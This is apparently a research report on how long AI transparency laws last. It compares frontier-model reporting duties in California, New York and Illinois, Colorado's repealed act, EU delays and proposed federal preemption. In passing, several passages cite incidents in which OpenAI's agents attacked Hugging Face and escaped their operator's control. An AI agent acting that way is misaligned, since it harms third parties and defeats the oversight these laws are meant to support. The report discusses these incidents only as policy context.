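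The federal bill would impose heavier duties on some companies than the state laws do. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If Larkfield had $300 million in annual revenue and spent $1.5 billion over those three years, it would have only the basic duties in California but would be a large developer under the federal bill. It would then have to publish a framework, pay for a yearly audit and publish a redacted audit report.

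Incident reporting would improve. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and would have to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack if the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though a federal lawsuit would take priority.

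A licensed verification organisation would also have to continuously assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law contains anything this strong. The bill would preempt disclosure laws but create much tougher substantive duties.

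It would also create new ways for disclosure to weaken:

- The preemption clause applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state could not require risk disclosures from a developer whose model took 8 × 10^25 operations, although that developer would owe no federal ones.
- Commerce could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Companies that fell below them would lose their federal duties, and states could not fill the gap.
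- The clause has no delayed start, whereas Commerce would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. For up to six months, developers might have nowhere to send a report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's protections for employees might survive, because the bill's three subjects cover statements by developers and outside assessments, not reports by employees. But the state would then protect employees who expose problems under a law it could no longer fully enforce.

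#### The Senate draft

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

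The bill would override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could say which disclosures would end. Under the reported terms, the public would get no information in return. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. If the final bill followed these terms and overrode state frontier AI laws, officials might learn more about new models than they do now, while researchers and journalists might learn less.

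| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties that would end | Those that specifically regulate model development | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Not published |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date | Not published |
| AB 2013 | Would end | Would probably survive | Unclear |
| Information for the public | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks, release reports and redacted audit reports | None reported |
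| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | None reported |
| Outside checks | Licensed verification every six months | Yearly audits, plus continuous verification for the largest developers | Testing, with the tester in dispute |

### After the November 2026 elections

Congress passed none of these bills before the elections. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance by then was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month.

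Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so she and Obernolte will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

The new majority could give Trahan more influence over the text, but preemption might remain, since she has sponsored it herself. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Unless Congress acts in the next few weeks, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws will take effect in January with no federal statute preempting them.

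## Which features go with survival

Governments often kept some of a law's duties and ended or delayed others, so the table lists the duties separately. It includes several substantive duties, such as audits, because legislators often weighed these against disclosures. A duty counts as attacked if officials formally considered ending or weakening it, or if a company sued over it.

| Duty | Legal form | In force when attacked? | Who had to comply | Already common practice? | Organised defenders | Outcome by December 2026 |
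|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Commerce on frontier models | Executive order | Yes | At most about 15 large developers | No | None | Revoked |
| Notices to people affected by federal AI | Budget office memo | Yes | Federal agencies | No | None prominent | Removed |
| Federal impact assessments and appeals | Budget office memo | Yes | Federal agencies | No | None prominent | Mostly kept |
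| Federal AI inventories | Statute, order and memo | Yes | Federal agencies | Yes | None prominent | Kept |
| Health software model cards | Agency rule | Yes | Up to 444 developers | No | Informatics professionals, California | Removed from December 28 |
| Colorado: duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments | State statute | No | Many companies | No | Advocacy groups | Repealed |
| Colorado: public statements, reports to the attorney general | State statute | No | Many companies | No | Advocacy groups | Repealed |
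| Colorado: notices and explanations | State statute | No | Many companies | In lending | Advocacy groups | Narrowed |
| EU: documentation and notices for high-risk systems | EU regulation | No | Many companies | Unclear | Consumer groups, unions | Delayed |
| EU: registration of systems judged exempt | EU regulation | No | Many companies | No | Consumer groups, doctors | Narrowed |
| EU: chatbot notices, deepfake labels | EU regulation | Not attacked | Many companies | Unclear | Not needed | Started on time |
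| EU: marking of AI-generated content | EU regulation | No | Many companies | Unclear | Unclear | Delayed for older systems |
| California: training data summaries | State statute | No | Many companies | No | Academics, advocacy groups | In force |
| California: safety frameworks, release reports | State statute | Yes | A few developers | Yes | Safety groups, Anthropic | In force |
| California: incident reports | State statute | Yes | A few developers | No | Safety groups, Anthropic | In force |
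| New York: frameworks, incident reports | State statute | No | A few developers | Partly | Unclear | Narrowed |
| Illinois: yearly audits | State statute | No | A few developers | No | Unclear | Due to start in January 2028 |
| New York City: bias audits of hiring tools | City law | No | Many employers | No | Few | In force after two delays |

Officials ended five of the 18 duties and narrowed or delayed seven. The other six are unchanged, although Illinois's audits have not started.

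### Legal form and changes of party

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of North Carolina's AI policy, briefly compares federal, European and Canadian rules and concludes that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". The table partly supports this conclusion. Three of the four duties that rested only on an executive order, a memo or an agency rule have ended, compared with two of the 14 that legislatures enacted.

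The three executive duties that did not survive were all Biden policies that the Trump administration ended. Their legal form made them easy to remove, and the change of party gave officials a reason to do so, so these cases can't show how much each factor mattered.

The fourth executive duty is slight evidence that a duty could survive a change of party without a statute of its own, if the new administration agreed with it. Trump's budget office mostly kept the impact assessments and appeals from Biden's memo, but dropped the notices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes speeding up federal AI use while keeping public trust as an aim shared by three administrations.

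*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), bases the federal inventories on a statute, an executive order and a memo, although Gaikwad and colleagues treat them as an executive measure that lasted. Having all three may protect the inventories better than any one would.

Colorado's 2024 act is the best counterexample to the claim that statutes last, because the legislature repealed it two years after passing it. The health department's model card rule, though only an agency rule, will have lasted longer, at three years from publication. Canada also relies on a Treasury Board directive, which the executive can amend, to let people challenge automated government decisions. Its proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025.

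A statute protects a transparency duty from a president or governor acting alone, but much less from the legislators who passed it if they change their minds. That happened in Colorado without a change of party, since the same governor signed both the original act and its repeal. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says he signed the repeal "likely in response" to federal pressure, but he had been criticising the original act since Biden was president.

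State frontier laws haven't faced a comparable test, because no Republican-controlled legislature has yet had a chance to repeal one. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) lists these laws under Democratic states.

### Duties already in force

Patashnik's work on reforms suggests that a duty should be safer once it is in force, because companies have paid the starting costs and people have begun to rely on it. The table gives a mixed answer:

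| When the attack came | Duties attacked | Still exist | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duty started | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| While it was in force | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Transparency duties attacked before they took effect more often survived in some form, but officials more often left a duty unchanged if it was already in force. There are so few cases that one different outcome would noticeably change either comparison.

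The results differ partly because officials can postpone a duty that hasn't started, which satisfies some opponents without ending the duty. Once a duty is in force, officials are more likely to have to choose between keeping it and removing it. The starting date therefore seems to affect how officials weaken a duty as well as whether they do.

A duty can be rolled back even after it takes effect, and model cards are the best example. They had been available for almost two years, but supporters couldn't show how often anyone read them, and developers would have had to keep paying for updates. Being in force probably helps a duty survive only if supporters can prove that people rely on it, or if companies have spent money complying that they can't recover through repeal.

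California's training data law is an exception because its survival so far hasn't depended on whether people use the summaries it requires. xAI sued before the law took effect and lost its first request to block it. The court based that decision on the strength of xAI's legal arguments.

### Whether disclosure lasts longer than other duties

Colorado's legislators deleted the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments but kept the notices, which suggests that disclosure rules are more likely to survive than rules about conduct. Brennen found the same pattern nationally, describing a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination while states continued to pass narrower consumer protection laws. Debevoise had observed in *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025) that states were turning to rules for particular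 uses of AI as broad laws stalled.

Disclosure duties do not always outlast substantive ones. Model cards were disclosures, and so were two of the duties Colorado legislators repealed, the public statements and the reports to the attorney general. The federal budget office kept impact assessments and dropped notices, the reverse of what Colorado did. Illinois law still requires audits, which are also substantive.

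The cost of compliance explains these outcomes better than whether a law regulates disclosure or conduct. A Colorado lender can comply with the new law partly by adapting notices it already sends. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new law's consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so lenders have had decades to set up such procedures. Model cards, by contrast, were new and required continuing work.

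Legal risk is part of the burden of a transparency mandate. A company might have needed only a few hours to write a report to Colorado's attorney general, but it would have been telling the only official who could sue under the act that its software had discriminated. The public statements were also easy to post, but much of their content was about how companies managed discrimination risks, so they had less purpose once legislators removed the duty to manage those risks.

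The federal case may be an exception because agencies paid for both the notices and the assessments, so companies had little reason to lobby against either. The administration might have considered the notices more burdensome because agencies would have had to send one for each adverse decision, whereas one assessment could cover a whole system. But the administration gave no direct evidence of this, and such an explanation is easy to invent after the fact.

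Explanations based on cost are generally weak because nobody has measured what most of these duties cost, so analysts can easily conclude that a duty was expensive just because officials removed it. Illinois's audits are the clearest case of an expensive duty that officials have left alone, but developers won't pay for one until 2028.

### Whether companies were already doing it

CSIS found that successful frontier bills matched existing practice. Among the duties in the table, only California's safety frameworks and the federal inventories clearly did, and both have lasted.

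Mandates did not have to match existing company practice to survive, however. California's requirements for training data summaries and incident reports were new to most companies, and both are still in force. Both cost less to meet than an audit requirement, so low cost is again the more general explanation for survival.

CSIS's evidence is also mostly about which bills passed, and the reasons a bill passes can differ from the reasons a law lasts. Legislators need a majority to enact a new duty, but its supporters can later defend it by blocking a repeal. Duties that match what companies already do probably fare better at both stages because companies have less reason to object. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, passed by wide margins although most of its duties were new to companies, but it did not last.

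A duty that copies existing practice may also last because it changes little. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of technical standards, but warns that the law's reports could become "a mere administrative formality". Its example is the quarterly risk summaries, which large developers must file even if nothing has changed.

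### Covering only a few wealthy companies

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to a few large developers, which can afford the paperwork. Smaller developers have less reason to campaign against duties that don't apply to them. But Colorado's act gave employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and many other businesses a reason to oppose it.

Biden's reporting requirement is the best evidence that a narrow scope doesn't guarantee survival. It used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and covered similarly few companies, but the next president was able to end it on his own.

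These two duties covered similar risks and about the same number of similar companies, so the number of companies can't explain why only one survived. The duties differed in legal form, in whether the public could see any of the information, and in who controlled the government responsible for them. Any of these differences could explain it.

Regulating only a few companies can even make a duty more vulnerable, since Fung and colleagues predict strong opposition when costs are concentrated. Frontier developers are few, rich and already well represented in Washington, but some of them, notably Anthropic, wanted SB 53, which seems to have helped it.

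*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, a group that represents startups, argues that the frontier laws may suit the largest developers but still affect the smaller companies that build on their models. If so, those companies could later oppose the laws, even though the laws impose no reporting duties on them.

### Similar laws in several places

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider this convergence more important than the remaining differences. CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", in which later bills moved toward the acceptable standard California had set.

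A duty could be better protected if other states copy it. A company gains less from a repeal in New York if it must still publish the same framework in California. A company that already complies in one state also spends little more to comply in another, so it has less reason to oppose the next bill.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a 2025 amendment postponed the start of SB 942, California's law on identifying AI-generated content, to August 2, 2026. The EU's labelling and marking duties started on the same day. A company can use some of the same engineering work to comply with both.

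Colorado and the EU had similar duties on high-risk systems, but that similarity didn't protect them. Colorado repealed most of its duties, and the EU delayed its own. Companies in both places objected to duties that were costly or unclear, so a similar law elsewhere could draw the same objections.

Congress can also override similar state laws more easily, because a single preemption clause can cover all of them, as the FRONTIER Act's would. Lock-in therefore protects these laws better against repeal by individual states than against federal preemption.

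### Notices that ordinary people see

The EU's duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot started on time, and nobody with the power to delay it seriously tried to. Similar rules have spread quickly in the United States. Two Democratic-controlled states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. By July 1, 2026, Brennen counted 14 more, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled ones. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human.

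A notice telling people they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing and is easy to explain to voters. A legislator who voted to remove it would have to argue that people shouldn't know this.

Those reasons don't apply equally to every simple notice. The Trump administration removed the duty to tell people that AI had contributed to a federal decision against them. Colorado kept its notices but weakened them. A person who has lost a benefit or a loan can use a notice to challenge the decision, but someone who learns that a customer service assistant is a chatbot usually has nothing to appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues similarly distinguish duties that help a government see its own AI systems from duties that let affected people challenge them.

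Most of the chatbot laws also deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and Trump's December 2025 order told officials not to propose preempting state child safety laws. Brennen thinks this may have encouraged states to pass the chatbot laws. The warnings may therefore have succeeded partly because of the child protection rules in the same laws.

### Organised defenders

ASTP/ONC removed the model card requirement even though most commenters supported it. In the final HTI-5 rule, the agency linked its changes to two Trump orders on cutting regulation. An agency doesn't have to follow the majority of comments, and its leaders answer to the president.

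Defenders had more success in Brussels, where consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities helped save the requirement to register systems judged exempt. These groups could appeal to two institutions that had to approve any decision to remove it, whereas the health department could finalise its rule without a vote.

Support therefore seems to matter more when decision-makers depend on it, or when supporters can persuade a separate institution to refuse the rollback. This conclusion rests mainly on two cases that also differed in how much work they required. Filling in a registration form takes much less work than keeping a set of model cards up to date.

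The federal inventories survived without a comparable campaign behind them. Few of the groups that defended the other duties regularly used the disclosures, partly because several of the duties had not yet produced any. The table is therefore only a weak test of the theory that regular users protect a disclosure law.

### The limits of 18 cases

The 18 duties come from only 11 laws, rules and other instruments, and the count depends on how finely each one is divided into rows. A single vote decided what happened to all three groups of Colorado duties, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

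Many features also occur together, so if all of the frontier laws survive, the table won't show which feature saved them. These laws cover few companies, resemble one another, come from states controlled by Democrats and cost large developers fairly little to follow. A better test would be a frontier law in a Republican state, or one that required something expensive from hundreds of companies.

Observers can easily judge a law too early. After Colorado's legislators postponed the 2024 act in August 2025, Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* called it "still standing", although more than 150 lobbyists had worked on the special session. The legislature repealed the act nine months later. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) had warned that the delay gave industry another legislative session to weaken or repeal it.

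SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to assess how the new transparency laws would affect companies' risk management. It is also too early to know how long these laws will last, since the Toxics Release Inventory was 20 years old when the Bush administration made its biggest cut. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) compares six kinds of law on misinformation and finds that those letting officials decide what is true are especially vulnerable in court, but it calls rules on the origin of content too new to judge.

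#### Laws that survived because legislators weakened them first

The table leaves out bills that never became law. Only seven of the 43 documents on labelling AI-generated content in *AI Watermarking* had been enacted. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers 386 state bills from 2025. About 15.5% of those on transparency and trust had passed by October, compared with 38.6% of those on responsible governance.

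The overall passage rates make transparency bills look less popular than they were, because about 80% of them were still pending and only around 4.5% had failed. Among decided bills, roughly 78% of the transparency bills had passed, compared with 88% of the governance bills, a much smaller gap than in the overall rates. However, legislators may have been leaving the hardest transparency bills pending.

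Bills that pass have often already lost their most contested parts. California's training data bill originally required "a description" of the data. Shen and colleagues report that legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary", limited the law to generative AI and let developers give general ranges for the amount of data. Legislators also removed a provision from New York's frontier bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk.

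A duty can look durable because its opponents won before tracking began. If survival were measured from a bill's first draft, SB 53 would count as a heavily narrowed version of SB 1047. That would weaken the case that choosing disclosure makes a law last, and suggest instead that opponents stop fighting once the parts they dislike most have been removed.

### If delay and narrowing count as failure

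Jones Walker argues that the EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties rather than withdrawn them, which is legally correct because the duties remain in the Act. But companies don't have to comply with most of them until December 2027 at the earliest, and some existing systems may stay exempt after that. By a stricter standard, a duty survives only if officials change neither its content nor its starting date.

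| Group of duties | Still exist | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted by a legislature | 12 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Resting only on executive action | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| A few frontier developers must comply | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Many companies must comply | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Clearly matched existing practice | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Duties enacted by a legislature do better on both standards, but more than half fail the stricter one because legislators weakened, delayed or repealed them. A duty set by statute is less likely to be removed completely than one set by executive order, but it still isn't likely that companies will have to meet all of its original requirements on the original date.

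The case for covering only a few companies becomes stronger, but two of the three unchanged frontier duties come from SB 53, and the third, Illinois's audit requirement, doesn't start for more than a year. If Illinois delayed its audits, two of the five frontier duties would be unchanged, compared with two of the ten other duties.

The argument for simple notices now rests on fewer cases. Chatbot notices and deepfake labels in the EU still count as successes. Colorado's notices do not, because applicants lost the right to be told the main reasons for a decision. The EU's notices about high-risk systems don't count either, because they were delayed.

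A drawback of the stricter standard is that it treats very different changes alike. The EU shortened a registration form, while Colorado repealed its impact assessments entirely. Counting both as failures hides the success of the groups that saved the form.

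## How durable frontier model reporting is likely to be

Unless Congress intervenes, most of the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois will probably still be in force at the end of 2028. They are set by statute and cost large developers fairly little, and California is considering stronger ones. If they end, it will most likely be because a federal law overrides all three states at once, although the main House bill would replace most of the state duties with similar federal ones.

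### The outlook for each duty

The last column is a judgement about whether companies will still have the duty at the end of 2028, under state or federal law.

| Duty | Main support | Main threat | Event that would end it | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Large developers already write them | Compelled speech claims | Preemption without a replacement, or appeals court rulings against the state laws | Likely to last |
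| Release reports | Mostly plain facts that developers already publish | Preemption of the risk summaries in them | Preemption without a replacement | Likely to last |
| Confidential risk summaries | Short and private | No outside users | A federal law that replaces the other duties and omits this one | Uncertain |
| Incident reports | Concern since the Hugging Face attack | A federal law that offers other safeguards instead | Preemption without a replacement | Very likely to last in some form |
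| Whistleblower protection | Employees can enforce it themselves | Broad preemption | Repeal, or a federal law covering AI companies' treatment of employees | Likely to last |
| Independent audits | Near-unanimous votes in Illinois | Cost, and a start date in 2028 | Repeal or delay before the first audit | More likely than not to start, but the least secure |

A court would probably remove one duty at a time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest of the law stays in force. If the Ninth Circuit held that California can't make Larkfield explain its risk thresholds, Larkfield would still have to report incidents and publish the rest of its framework. But it would no longer have to disclose which test results would make it treat a model as dangerous, so California would find it harder to show that Larkfield had broken its own rules.

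The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers disclosures about catastrophic risk. A state could probably still require Larkfield to publish a model's release date and supported languages, but these are the least useful parts of a release report.

The confidential risk summaries have the weakest support. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no express duty to review the summaries. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a defence contract barred Larkfield from disclosing certain test results for a model, Larkfield might be able to leave them out of its summary. Federal officials could therefore weaken the reporting duty through contracts, without a new law.

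Incident reporting is in a stronger position because almost everyone involved accepts that the government should hear about serious incidents. The main danger is the Senate draft that Stan described, because no one has reported that it includes incident reporting.

SB 53's whistleblower protections depend less on the attorney general than its other requirements do, because employees can bring their own cases and recover legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections are in California's Labor Code, separate from the reporting duties, and they cover warnings about a specific and substantial danger even if the company broke no reporting rule. New York's law has no whistleblower section.

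Audit requirements have a poor record of surviving the legislative process. CSIS notes that legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, and that New York's requirement was also dropped. Illinois kept its version, and its House passed SB 315 unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That support is encouraging but does not guarantee that the requirement will last, since Colorado's 2024 act also passed comfortably and never properly took effect.

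### Durability and strength

California and New York enacted their laws only after removing the strongest duties. Developers have little reason to fight a law that requires little more than they already publish, but such a law also changes little. This suggests that legislators cannot make a law both strong and durable.

Weakening a reporting duty doesn't necessarily make it more durable, because a very weak duty has few defenders. A quarterly summary that reports no change might take Larkfield an afternoon to write, but nobody would campaign to save it. Model cards for health software were hard to defend because their supporters couldn't show that people used them. A stronger duty is more burdensome for companies, but it can also give more people a reason to defend it.

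The safest changes are therefore those that add a lot of information at little cost. One example is requiring a report whenever someone steals model weights, even if nobody is hurt. Thefts should be rare, so there would be little paperwork, and security agencies would badly want the information. Audits are a harder case because they cost more, though an auditing industry would have its own reasons to lobby for them. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted laws on independent verification organisations, which may help such an industry grow.

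OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it the following year, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fung and colleagues' theory implies that such opportunities pass as attention fades, so legislators who want more than disclosure may have a better chance in 2027 than later.

### Is modest disclosure a base to build on?

Supporters of SB 53 present it as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings describes California's approach as building the evidence that later regulation will need. In Illinois, advocates of SB 315 called it only a first step, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. In SB 53 itself, California's legislators found that smaller developers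 might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that SB 53 is a good first step for California, but calls it "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objects that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies say, no minimum standard for their precautions, no way for an agency to update it and no emergency powers.

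On verification, defenders can point to the penalties for false statements and the protection for employees who expose them. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that without outside checks, the state will probably catch only fairly egregious violations. The evidence so far supports the critics. The Midas Project could compare only public documents, and California learned from an investigation after an attack how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

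The lack of a minimum standard is a more basic problem. A company could comply by stating in its framework that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Supporters would answer that few companies want to admit this, and that an admission would show legislators where a rule is needed. That is a fair reply if legislators can act before the company's model causes serious harm, but a much weaker one otherwise.

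Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model shows the limits of disclosure in an emergency. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. The US government did use export controls against Mythos two months later, but those controls were designed for another purpose.

The two sides differ most on whether anyone will improve the law later. SB 53's supporters have some evidence that California legislators might, since Newsom ordered proposals for amendments within a year of the law taking effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that active state legislatures can revise their laws, but it worries that Congress could copy SB 53, override the states and then take years to fix any gaps. It therefore wants a federal agency to be able to adjust definitions and reporting duties.

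However, an agency that can expand a duty can usually shrink it too, as the health department did with model cards. Congress could reduce this danger by setting minimum duties in the statute and letting the agency only add to them, but companies would resist a power that could only increase their obligations. SB 53 is a reasonable base for a state that can amend it, but it would be much harder to defend as a national law that stopped states from going further.

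### Design choices that affect survival

#### Accepting an equivalent federal rule

All three states let developers comply through a federal standard, but on different terms. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. The federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and breaking it counts as a violation of state law. Illinois extends the option to its whole act, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

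Suppose California accepted a federal rule in place of its own reporting duty, and Larkfield chose to follow it. If the federal government later weakened that rule, California's office would have to withdraw its approval, and Larkfield would again have to report to the state. The clause lets developers avoid reporting twice while the state keeps a fallback. But it can't help if Congress preempts the state duty altogether. California might also stop receiving reports while the federal rule applied, a problem New York avoids by requiring developers to send it copies.

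Illinois's law would not harmonize with a federal law that lacks audits. Carahsoft, which resells technology to governments, therefore overstates the case when it tells customers that the Illinois law "harmonizes automatically" if Congress acts.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a rival to SB 315, had a cruder version, under which the act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Even a weak federal rule might have ended it, and a later repeal of that rule could have left Illinois with neither state nor federal requirements.

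#### Thresholds that officials can update

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers, and whether developers can tell before they start training a model if the law will cover them.

Fixed thresholds will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep the number of opponents small, which may help the law last, but it could also exempt models that are still dangerous. Only California's legislators can change the state's threshold, so a hostile agency can't raise it to narrow the law's coverage. The EU's AI Office can act faster because it can designate a model below the usual threshold.

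#### Fees that fund the regulator

New York and Illinois divide the cost of running their programmes among large developers. If New York's office cost $3 million a year and six developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but far more than Colorado's attorney general received to enforce the new law there. California's SB 53 has no such fee, so its programme must compete for money with everything else in the state budget.

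A developer that pays for its regulator has a reason to object when the regulator's budget grows, and legislators can still limit spending. But the fee comes with a requirement that large developers file a statement before they operate a frontier model in either state, and officials must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will let outsiders see which companies accept that they are covered, which New York City's law on hiring tools never did.

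#### A named user for each disclosure

A reporting duty is easier to defend if a particular person or office has to use the information. SB 53 partly meets this condition because it requires the emergency office to review incident reports. Illinois requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their release reports machine-readable, which should help researchers compare companies, but it doesn't assign anyone to compare them.

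California could require its emergency office to read each confidential summary and tell the developer within 60 days whether it has questions. The office would then notice if the summaries stopped arriving. But reporting that relies on one agency to use the reports can end if that agency's leadership changes. Reports under Biden's order went to the Commerce Department, and they ended when a new president took control of the department. Naming two independent users reduces that risk, as Illinois does by sending incident reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general.

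#### Confidential filing with public summaries

Confidential filing protects trade secrets and lets developers describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It also keeps journalists and researchers from using the reports regularly. The states try to make up for this with yearly anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The summaries must cover incidents, but none of the three laws expressly requires them to cover the assessments of internal use. SB 53 also requires the office to send California's summary to legislators and the governor, but not expressly to post it online. Publishing the number of reports of each kind, including zeros, would be a simple improvement. If California published a zero for losses of control in 2026, anyone who had read about the Hugging Face attack would see how little the definition covers.

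#### Expiry dates

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no expiry date, so their opponents have to win a vote to end them. If the laws were temporary, their supporters would have to keep finding bills to renew them and winning the votes. For example, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

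An expiry date forces legislators to review a law that may be out of date, and it can win over those who would reject a permanent one. But a mandatory review can also make legislators revisit the law, and the duty stays in force if they do nothing. Expiry dates are more useful for limiting preemption. The June draft limited preemption to three years, after which state duties would have revived unless Congress voted again. The FRONTIER Act dropped that limit.

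### Who would still ask for the information

If Congress ended the state duties without replacing them, some disclosure would continue. Developers published frameworks before any state required them to, and the EU's rules would still apply to models sold there. But voluntary promises have a mixed record. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. The Midas Project, in a tracker cited by CSIS, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping them and gave the other leading developers a C or worse.

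Large customers could do more than the public can because they can refuse to buy, though small customers have much less bargaining power. Carahsoft tells state and local agencies in Illinois that they can now expect covered vendors to have frameworks and transparency reports, and that procurement officers will have to consider these. An agency could write the same requirement into its contracts and keep it there if the statute no longer applied. The White House's March 2026 proposals would have left states in control of their own agencies' use of AI, so such contract terms might survive preemption. Hospitals offer a precedent, since AMIA reported in 2026 that health systems were already asking vendors for model cards.

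An insurer that covers Larkfield's liability could ask for its test results and incident history, and charge more if they were poor. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. With a $100 million limit, a $200 million disaster and a $20 billion one would cost it the same, so it has little reason to investigate the extreme risks that the frontier laws address. Investors' losses are capped too, because a shareholder can lose no more than her stake.

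Securities filings rest on federal law, so a bill aimed at state AI laws would not affect them. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face lawsuits for misleading statements. But this test does not cover information that matters only to public safety. A company with $100 billion in revenue might decide that losing control of a model was too minor to disclose if nobody was hurt.

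Private demand would therefore preserve general descriptions of safety practices better than incident reports. A bank that relies on Larkfield's model might insist on hearing about a serious failure, but Larkfield could require a confidentiality agreement first, and other companies exposed to the same fault would not hear about it.
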